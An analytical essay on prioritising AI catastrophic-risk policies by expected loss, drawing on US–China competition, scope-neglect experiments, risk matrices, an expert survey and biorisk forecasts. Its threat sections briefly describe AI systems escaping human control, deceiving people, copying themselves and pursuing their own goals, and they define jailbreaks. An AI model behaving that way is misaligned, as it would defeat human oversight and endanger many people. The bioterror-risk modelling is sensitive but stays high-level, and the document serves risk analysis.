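# Ranking policies against catastrophic AI risk by the size of the risk, under international competition

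## The ranking problem: large risks, many policies and rival states

Policies against catastrophic AI risk are government measures meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing death or lasting harm on a very large scale. They range from safety tests inside companies to treaties between states. Governments have far more proposals than they can enact, and the dangers differ in size by factors of thousands or more. One way to choose is to rank the policies by how much loss each would avert. Ranking is harder when rival states are building the same technology, because a policy that works well in one country may lose much of its effect, or even backfire, if another country carries on as before.

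Few AI bills in the United States become law. By about February 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced 145 and passed one, according to Legis1's legislative bulletin *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. One of the few others to come near a vote would help small businesses use AI tools. State legislatures pass more. The tracker in MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* shows fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Nearly 100 of the 2024 bills became law, or fewer than one in six. Counts vary by source (Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* gives "over 1,000" for 2025), and they somewhat overstate how many policies there are to choose from, since legislators introduce many bills that duplicate others or that they do not expect to pass.

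Bills are only some of the proposals available. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the research literature, lists temporary or permanent pauses on development, licences, safety practices inside laboratories, controls on the inputs to AI, new domestic agencies, international research hubs, and agreements between two or more states. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, gives policymakers a shorter list. It recommends better testing, early-warning indicators, stricter rules for the most capable systems, rules for high-stakes uses, help for defenders, and preparation for failures. It argues that all six depend on governments first hiring people who understand the technology. It does not estimate how much risk each measure would remove, so a minister with time for only one would have to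 look elsewhere for a reason to choose it.

### Scope sensitivity and expected loss

Scope sensitivity means giving a risk or policy more weight as the number of people affected or the size of the loss grows. Psychologists use the term "scope neglect" for the opposite tendency, which is to value a problem about the same whatever its size.

"Scope-sensitive policy" is not an established technical term and could mean two things. One is a rule for ranking policies that gives more weight to those that avert larger losses. The other is a regulation whose duties grow with the capability of the AI system, so that the maker of a weak model has few duties while the maker of a very powerful one must guard it against theft, control who has access and report incidents. The Federation of American Scientists recommends this kind of regulation under the name "risk-tiered governance". A government could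 adopt tiered duties without comparing them with other policies, or rank all its options by the losses they avert and find that tiered duties come low on the list. From here on, the term means the ranking rule.

The ranking rule needs a common measure for certain and uncertain harms. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. For example, a 1% chance of 100 million deaths is an expected loss of one million deaths. "Expected" here is a statistical term for the average over many repetitions, not a forecast of the actual death toll.

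National-security analysts also often divide risk into threat (who might act, and why), vulnerability (where systems could fail) and consequence (what happens when they do). The Federation of American Scientists uses this scheme, which roughly matches multiplying probability by loss. Threat and vulnerability affect the probability, and consequence is the loss. A government can therefore reduce the expected loss by lowering either one. Safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping someone build a biological weapon make an attack less likely, while a vaccine stockpile reduces deaths if an attack happens anyway.

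Harms fall into three classes by size. Ordinary harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, may be serious and frequent but stay well below a million deaths. A catastrophic risk is the chance of a loss on the scale of a million deaths or more. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, eighty times as many as a catastrophe with 100 million deaths, and it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Ethicists disagree about whether to count those later generations, and much of the ranking can depend on the answer. A permanent tyranny might kill relatively few people, so a death count alone would miss most of its harm. The million-death line is a convention, and authors who estimate the chance of an AI "catastrophe"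 draw it in different places.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Misuse is the route that needs the fewest assumptions about future technology. AI could help people make chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, or attack the computers that run essential services. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI tools cut the time, money and expertise needed at each step of a cyberattack, from scouting the target to writing the code that breaks in, and one breach can then spread through connected systems.

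A second danger is war, because armed forces that rely on AI in a crisis may misread each other or act faster than their commanders can think. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Some analysts expect self-improving systems to become vastly more capable than humans, and doubt that anyone could then restrain them. The briefing covers all of these dangers but leaves out concentration of power, in which a government, company or small group uses a decisive lead in AI to dominate everyone else.

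People who study these dangers disagree widely about how likely they are. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim describe three camps. One regards AI as overhyped, another as a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades, and a third as a possible path to systems beyond human control. Someone in the second camp could agree with someone in the third about how many people an AI catastrophe would kill and still rank the policies differently, because they would multiply that number by very different probabilities.

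### Who is competing

A race is a contest in which states or companies gain by reaching a capability first and so have reason to spend less on safety. The main state rivals in AI are the United States and China, which Chatham House, a London research institute, places far ahead of the rest of the world. It says they are competing to build artificial general intelligence or "superintelligence", systems that equal or surpass people across most intellectual work, which would bring a strategic advantage that no rival could match. Opponents of a slowdown often argue that the other side would get there first.

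The American lead is a matter of months. In April 2026 a US government testing centre examined V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about eight months behind the most capable general-purpose systems of the time (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). Another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models. The analyst Chris McGuire made a weaker claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, calling it probably the most capable Chinese model. By late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months, so the gap does not seem to have closed.

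A lead of that length limits what one country can do alone. If a safety rule delayed American companies by a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would be gone before the year ended. But Chinese companies might also slow down if they depend on American work. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Washington accuses them of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one, and that Beijing denies it. The United States also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most powerful chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and the Commerce Department had just tightened the limits again, including those on chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres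 abroad.

In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also plan to share methods of testing AI systems in a new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report mentions no way for either side to check on the other. The presidents differed on regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*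 (2026). None of these agreements limits what either country may build, so they don't contradict Chatham House's judgement that binding international coordination is difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions.

Companies compete as well as states. Chatham House argues that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private firms such as Google and OpenAI make the most consequential decisions about AI, in a market that rewards secrecy and speed. It cites an industry estimate that the largest data-centre operators will make $527 billion of capital investments in 2026. The European Union, by comparison, allotted €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Some of that gap is expected, since data centres cost more than inspectors, but regulators also mostly lack the computing power and staff to test the leading models themselves, and they rely on what developers report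 or choose to show them. A law may therefore remove less risk than its text suggests.

### Comparing two policies

Suppose a government can enact only one of two policies. Policy A halves a harm that would otherwise certainly kill 1,000 people a year for ten years. Policy B removes 2% of the risk of a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening in the same decade and would kill 100 million people.

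- Policy A: 1,000 deaths × 10 years × 50% = 5,000 lives saved
- Policy B: 100,000,000 deaths × 1% × 2% = 20,000 lives saved in expectation

The 2% is a share of the original risk, so the probability falls by only 0.02 percentage points, from 1% to 0.98%. Policy B still comes out four times better than Policy A, even though Policy A halves its problem and Policy B leaves nearly all of its own in place.

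Policy B would do no better than Policy A if the chance of the catastrophe were 0.25% instead of 1%, if the death toll were 25 million, or if Policy B removed only 0.5% of the risk. Halving any two of the three original estimates would have the same effect. Errors of that size are easy to make in estimates about events that have never happened.

Some people would accept all these figures and still choose Policy A. It saves 5,000 people for certain, whereas Policy B has a one in 5,000 chance of saving 100 million and otherwise saves nobody, so a minister who chooses Policy B will almost certainly have no results to show. The argument for Policy B is that a government dealing with many separate risks over many decades will save more lives on average if it always chooses the policy with the highest expected number of lives saved. That argument is good for road safety but weaker for a disaster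 that could happen only once.

The sum also counts every death equally, wherever it occurs. If the catastrophe's victims were spread across the world in proportion to population, only about 4% of the 20,000, or some 800 people, would be American. If everyone Policy A saved were American, a US government that counted only its own citizens would choose Policy A.

Real policies need four further quantities. The share of the risk that a policy removes was simply given in the example, and for an actual law someone has to estimate it, often with little evidence. Next comes the share of that benefit that survives the reactions of rivals. If a dangerous activity moves to another country or speeds up there, part of the gain leaks away, and a policy that provokes a rival into taking larger risks could do net harm. Timing matters too. A treaty that takes eight years to negotiate does nothing about a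 system that arrives in three, and the Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask anyone who wants to wait for better evidence whether it will come before the chance to act has passed. Put together, these give a longer multiplication:

expected lives saved = probability of the event × deaths if it happens × share of the risk removed × share of the benefit that survives rivals' reactions × chance that the policy takes effect in time

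The fourth quantity is policy attention, the limited time and political effort of ministers, legislators and senior officials. The more of it a policy needs, the lower the policy should rank. Chatham House describes AI as still "a peripheral concern to decision-makers", though it expects their attention to grow within two years. As long as attention is a government's scarcest resource, the useful measure is lives saved per unit of attention. Policy B would then fall to second place if it took five times as much legislative time as Policy A.

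## Why officials respond weakly to the size of a risk

Ranking policies by expected loss gives a policy that saves four times as many lives four times the weight. In experiments, most people, including officials whose job is to judge government programmes, give it much less than that. The charts that governments use to compare dangers can make the problem worse, because they put risks of very different sizes in the same box.

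### Oiled birds and the dispute over surveys

In the best-known experiment on scope neglect, run in the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much their households would pay for nets to stop migrating waterfowl from drowning in ponds of waste oil. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the payment by a tenth.

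The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade argued in 1999 that people who hear such a question picture a single case, an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and base the amount they would pay on how the picture makes them feel. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the amount hardly changes. For the same reason, one vivid incident may move a government more than a larger danger that nobody can picture. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had suggested a related explanation in 1992, that people pay for the moral satisfaction of helping and get about as much of it from a small good cause as from a large one.

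Economists argued fiercely over the result, partly because a lot of money depended on it. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, surveys of this kind offered a way to put a price on the damage, and Exxon funded research by critics of the method, including the bird study. The critics concluded that respondents had no stable values for a survey to measure. Michael Hanemann, who defended the method, replied in 1994 that the bird survey was a poor one. Its interviewers stopped people in shopping malls, and its questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who went by the percentages had some reason to treat them alike. Richard Carson's 1997 review found that people did offer more for a larger benefit in most surveys that tested this.

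That check, called a scope test, is easy to pass. A survey passes if the average payment rises by more than chance would explain, so with enough respondents, a rise from $80 to $100 for a hundred times as many birds would pass. Carson could therefore be right that people notice size, even if they give it far too little weight for a ranking by expected loss. A less than proportional response may be reasonable for birds, since households have limited budgets and may care mainly that the species survives. It is harder to defend for human deaths, because the thousandth victim loses as much as the first.

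### An experiment with federal officials

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested people whose job is to judge programmes. Working with the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government unit that runs trials of public programmes, they invited 1,469 federal employees to take part in 2021. Only 191 (13%) did, from 22 agencies. About half worked at the departments of education and health, and the most common pay grade was one step below the top of the federal scale.

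Each official read about six hypothetical programmes, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. For each one the official picked the highest cost at which it would be worth funding, from a list that ran from less than $1,000 to $1 billion. The researchers randomly varied three features:

- the number of people the programme reached
- how long its effects lasted
- whether the reported result was something that matters in itself, such as joining a health group, or only a step towards it, such as clicking on an advertisement for the group

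When a programme's result was only a step towards the benefit, the description gave the conversion rate, for instance that one in 100 people who clicked went on to join. An official could therefore work out the total benefit in person-years, which was 1,000 times as large for the best version of a programme as for the worst.

Toma and Bell summarised the answers as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which officials' valuation rises when the benefit rises by 1%. The elasticity was 0.33, whereas it would have been 1 if officials had offered twice as much money for twice the benefit. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact* gives a 90% confidence interval equivalent to 0.21 to 0.45, well below 1. Toma and Bell describe the result as a 33% higher valuation when the benefit doubles, which is slightly too high. They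 estimated the elasticity on logarithms, so the valuation is proportional to the benefit raised to the power 0.33. Doubling the benefit therefore raises the valuation by about 26%, and multiplying the benefit by 1,000 makes the valuation only about ten times as high.

Officials responded most to how long the effects lasted (0.58) and much less to the number of people reached (0.24), the feature closest to the size of a disaster. At 0.24, a programme that reached 100 times as many people would get about three times the money. Individual officials varied widely around the average. The most sensitive quarter raised their valuations roughly in proportion to the benefit, while the least sensitive quarter offered almost the same for the best programmes as for the worst.

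An official with an elasticity of 0.33 still values larger benefits above smaller ones, so they rank options correctly when all cost the same, but they can misrank options whose costs differ. If one programme has 100 times the benefit of another at ten times the cost, it is ten times better value. This official would value it only 4.6 times as much as the smaller programme, and so would turn it down. Officials are likely to rank policies against catastrophes too low for this reason if those policies take more money or legislative time than ordinary ones.

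Toma and Bell also wanted to know whether the officials cared little about size or just found the calculations hard, so they tested two decision aids. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person helped, using only numbers that the officials already had. The side-by-side display raised the elasticity by 0.26 and the calculator by 0.20. With the two aids pooled, the gain was 0.20 on a base of 0.33. Toma and Bell (2024) reported the same two figures in the version of the study published in the *Journal of Public Economics*.

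| Increase in benefit | Proportional response | Officials without help (0.33) | Officials with an aid (0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2.1 times | 3.4 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 4.6 times | 11 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 10 times | 39 times |

Easier arithmetic made the officials respond more strongly to size, so at least part of their weak response came from difficulty in turning several numbers into one value, not from indifference to size. A parallel experiment with 500 members of the US public had a similar result. Their elasticity was 0.21 without the aids and rose by 0.39 when they had both. Toma and Bell also asked another 250 people how much a valuation should change when the benefit grows tenfold, and the most common answer was tenfold.

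The aids worked mostly by lowering what officials would pay for weak programmes, and had little effect on what they would pay for the strongest. Even with the aids, officials would pay only about 39 times as much for 1,000 times the benefit.

The programmes in the experiment were ordinary and their effects were certain, so nobody had to weigh a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If officials respond weakly to size because the arithmetic is hard, small probabilities should weaken their response further, but the experiment did not test this. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that the experiment recorded first impressions and left out politics. Real funding decisions can take months and involve many colleagues, which might make officials more sensitive to size. On the other hand, Toma and Bell recruited many participants through the agencies' own evaluation staff,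 and these participants probably pay more attention to evidence than most officials do.

In a newer experiment, *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), 1,713 US local government employees saw pairs of hypothetical programmes and said which, if either, they would recommend. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect, and no other feature mattered even a third as much. This does not necessarily contradict Toma and Bell's result, because these officials always saw two programmes side by side, which is one of the conditions that made Toma and Bell's officials more sensitive. We also cannot tell from a choice between a large effect and none whether officials give an effect 100 times larger anything like 100 times the weight.

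The wording of an effect also mattered. Officials were over ten points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. Policy B, the catastrophe policy in the earlier example, cuts a 1% risk by 2%, or by 0.02 percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, but the first will probably win more support. Spohn and colleagues also found that officials took a large effect as a sign of a sound study, even when nothing else about the study had changed. So officials can also give size too much credit, which is a danger with AI because some of the largest claims have the least evidence behind them.

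### What a risk matrix hides

Governments and companies often compare dangers on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) uses a five-by-five grid. Officials estimate the chance that an event will happen within five years, or within two for deliberate attacks, and convert it to a score from 1 to 5. They then score the harm from 1 to 5 as well. Deaths are only one of the many kinds of harm they consider, which also include economic cost, environmental damage and disruption to essential services such as water and transport.

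| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 |

A 10% chance of killing 2,000 people and a 10% chance of killing 200,000 both score 4 for likelihood and 5 for deaths, so on those two measures the two risks share a cell. Their expected losses are 200 deaths and 20,000 deaths, but the grid doesn't show this hundredfold difference.

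The main problem is that the top band for deaths has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed everyone in Britain would get the same score as one that killed 1,001 people. The band is labelled "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey, uses that word for harm a thousand times larger, giving more than a million deaths as an example.

Both scales are logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the probability or the number of deaths, by about five on the British grid. This lets a train crash and a pandemic fit on one page, but it also makes large differences look small. It also makes the scores easy to misuse, and organisations often multiply the two to get a single rating when they should add them. A 3% chance of 100 deaths scores 3 on each scale, which gives a rating of 9. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths scores 1 and 5, which gives a rating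 of 5. The expected losses are three deaths and 1,000 deaths, so multiplying the scores ranks the much smaller risk higher.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices perform worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic risks and ordinary harms roughly follow this pattern.

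British officials score a disaster by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after they have set aside the highly unlikely ones. An internal method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives a good reason for this. Without a common rule, one department might submit its best case and another its worst. But for some hazards, most of the expected loss lies in the versions that officials set aside. If a hazard has a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing five million, the first version accounts for 200 expected deaths and the second for 5,000. A planner who used only the first would miss 96% of the expected deaths.

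### Where AI stands in the British register

The current edition is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a pandemic and a failure of the water supply now share the cell for a catastrophic impact and a 5–25% likelihood. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, or about 35 million people. If one in 100 of them died, the toll would be about 350,000. Water failure rose to the top impact score because officials now expect it to do much more damage to essential services. The shared cell is not evidence that the two would kill similar numbers of people, though they may well deserve equal attention from emergency planners.

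AI has no cell in the national risk matrix. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. It assesses such risks separately, in the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, on the grounds that ordinary scores for probability and impact work less well for them. That description fits misinformation or a slow loss of competitiveness, but not a sudden loss of control. Misuse of AI can at least enter the register through other risks, since departments must show how AI affects the emergencies they assess, such as cyberattacks. When a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios, the minister did not commit to this and replied that the science and technology department's own AI risk register covers them (Jarvis, 2026,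 *Artificial Intelligence*). The national matrix therefore doesn't show how the government thinks loss of control compares with a pandemic.

The government could fairly answer that its register exists to prepare for emergencies, not to divide up money. Many disasters have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or power cuts, which the same stockpiles and response teams can deal with. A planner who needs to know whether hospitals could be overwhelmed does not need a precise expected loss. Officials who follow the method paper leave out a scenario if a more likely one would have a similar impact. That makes sense for planning a response but less sense for prevention, because a natural pandemic and one engineered with the help of AI might put the same strain on hospitals but need quite different policies to prevent them.

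People also use the register in other ways, which weakens this defence. In its guide, the UK Government tells businesses and emergency planners that the standard scales let them compare threats accurately and set priorities. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption, treats the matrix as a ranking and names water failure and a pandemic as Britain's most severe risks. The scores also mainly count harm within the United Kingdom, so a disaster that killed millions abroad could rank below a domestic one that killed far fewer.

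### Ways to make size visible

Side-by-side comparison has the best evidence. The Office of Evaluation Sciences suggests that agencies make several funding decisions on the same day, or at least compare proposals, instead of considering each as it arrives. A cabinet committee could do the same with AI bills. However, the officials in Toma and Bell's experiment compared two versions of the same programme. Comparing an AI treaty with a road-safety law is harder, and the experiment does not show that side-by-side comparison would work as well there. The officials who saw both versions together were also better at telling which was larger than at judging how much larger it was.

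To rank policies by the size of the risk, officials need a common unit, such as cost per person helped or expected lives saved. The impact calculator in Toma and Bell's experiment gave them one, and it made them more sensitive to size. The same unit could replace the open-ended top band of a risk matrix, or a government could simply add more bands. Ten more bands above 1,000 deaths, each five times the last, would extend the scale past the world's population. Training officials to use such figures would probably not be enough. In the experiment, officials who had used an aid were no more sensitive to size once it was gone, so the figures have to be in the document that the minister reads when deciding.

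Estimates also need numerical ranges, because words are an unreliable way to convey likelihood. In the UK Government's 2025 register, the standard intelligence term for a 5–25% chance is "highly unlikely", but the 2026 guide calls the same chance "high" when it describes a pandemic. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues tested the wording of international climate reports on readers in 24 countries, and found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when a numerical range stood next to the words. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that a numerical range lowered trust in a figure only slightly, although officials sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less.

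It is less certain that officials would then act on the range. In Spohn and colleagues' experiment, raising the number of people in a study from 20 to 5,000 made officials only about three percentage points more likely to recommend the programme. Toma and Bell acknowledge that people also give more weight to whatever a decision aid makes easy to see, even if the number is poor. A briefing that listed Policy B at 20,000 expected lives saved and Policy A at 5,000 would make B look like the clear winner. But if the chance of the catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.25% to 4%, the entry for Policy B should read 5,000 to 80,000.

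## Estimating how large AI risks are and how far policies reduce them

To rank policies, officials need to estimate how large a risk each one addresses and how much of that risk it would remove. They can't base either estimate on a count of past AI catastrophes, so they rely mainly on expert judgement, with some help from models and a few experiments. Experts' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

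### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each one they spread 100 percentage points over a five-point severity scale, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely each level of harm was within five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures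 against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
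| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems can do things such as deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, regardless of who or what triggers the harm. In the survey, "competitive dynamics" means a race. The intervals show how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. They are a poor guide to how much individual experts disagreed. Experts disagreed most about the chance of a catastrophe.

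Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Pragmatic mitigations reduced that number to five: the three in the table that stayed above 10%, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed above 5%. The fall from 18 to five depends on the 10% threshold, which the researchers chose only as a convenient reference level. For example, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics each fell by about ten percentage points, but only competitive dynamics dropped below 10%.

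Combining the 18 figures into one would be a mistake, because the risks overlap and probably rise and fall together. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, 18 chances of 10% would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the researchers warn against this reading.

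The figures may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each of them rated the dangers they work on. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But those tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, so some of the gap between their estimates and the survey's is due to the different question.

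### Where the severity scale stops

Like the British risk matrix, the survey's scale has no upper limit on its top level. That level starts at a million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy, so a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills all eight billion both score 5. A disaster with far fewer deaths could also count as a catastrophe because of its financial damage. Hurricane Katrina, for example, did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

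Nobody can convert the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities into expected deaths, because some experts may have pictured a pandemic and others a financial crash.

Ranking by mean severity also wrongly treats each step on the scale as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, which the survey defines as 1 to 99 casualties, and another has a 25% chance of killing more than a million people and otherwise does negligible harm. The first risk ranks higher, with a mean severity of 3 compared with 2 for the second (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1), even though the second has an expected loss of at least 250,000 deaths. The survey's own results show a milder form of this problem. False information has a mean severity only 0.05 points below that of dangerous capabilities, but little more than half the chance of causing a catastrophe.

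The survey is also of limited help in choosing between policies. The researchers did not ask which measures would work, and they described the pragmatic mitigations in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different set of laws.

### From a forecast to deaths averted

Researchers can estimate a policy's effect by asking the same people how likely an event is with and without the policy. Multiplying the difference in probability by the number of deaths the event would cause gives the expected number of lives saved.

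For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

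The forecasts for safeguards assume a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. In that case the median expert put the yearly chance at 1.25%, or 0.4% if governments and companies took two measures. The first was to keep the most capable models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and to protect them against "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The second was mandatory DNA synthesis screening, a legal requirement that companies making custom DNA for laboratories check who each customer is and whether the order looks dangerous.

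The forecasters gave only probabilities, so the number of deaths has to come from another source. The lowest possible figure is the threshold of 100,000. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a higher figure of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by a lone attacker, with a range from 100,000 to ten million.

| Forecast for 2028 | Yearly chance | Expected deaths at 100,000 per epidemic | Expected deaths at 2.5 million per epidemic |
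|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 |
| AI helps half of non-experts, no new safeguards | 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 |
| Averted by the safeguards | 0.85 points | 850 | 21,250 |

The two measures remove 68% of the total risk in that scenario and about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. They save between 850 and 21,250 lives a year, depending entirely on the assumed size of the epidemic.

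The estimate of lives saved also depends on the scenario coming true. If there were a 10% chance that AI would help non-experts that much, the expected saving from this scenario would be 85 to 2,125 lives a year. Screening would add to that total by stopping some attackers who had no help from AI. The 0.4% is for both measures together, so a government that passed only a screening law would not get the whole benefit. A freely downloadable model from a rival country could also undo part of the benefit.

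Screening may become less effective as AI improves. The AI company Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026 and found that it could get designs past some screening checks, though not reliably. Anthropic doubts that the designs would work in a laboratory and plans to retire the test.

### Breaking a risk into steps

Righetti estimated the risk differently, by multiplying six quantities:

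- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a dangerous virus
- the share whom the authorities or other defences would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

A model like this makes a policy's effect easier to see, because each policy changes one or two of the quantities. Safeguards on AI models reduce the share of people who could make a virus, screening raises the share who are stopped, and vaccines reduce deaths. If screening raised the share stopped from one-third to two-thirds, half as many attackers would get through and expected deaths would halve, whatever the other five numbers were.

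Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza and helped them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the central estimate of deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower figures, with deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Righetti's 90% range for the higher-risk case spans a factor of about 250, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year.

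Because the range is so wide, the choice of average can greatly change a government's estimate. Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are medians, the middle results of many simulations. Expected loss is a mean, which a few enormous results can pull far above the median. If the uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the means are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. An official who compared the median for a catastrophe with the mean for road accidents would therefore underrate the catastrophe.

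### What happened when novices tried

Researchers can partly measure the second quantity in Righetti's list, the share of people who could make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests turned off.

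AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI succeeded more often at growing human cells (69% against 55%), though chance could explain the gap. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

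The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have somewhat lowered a novice's chances or more than doubled them, but a fivefold gain is probably ruled out for the models of that time.

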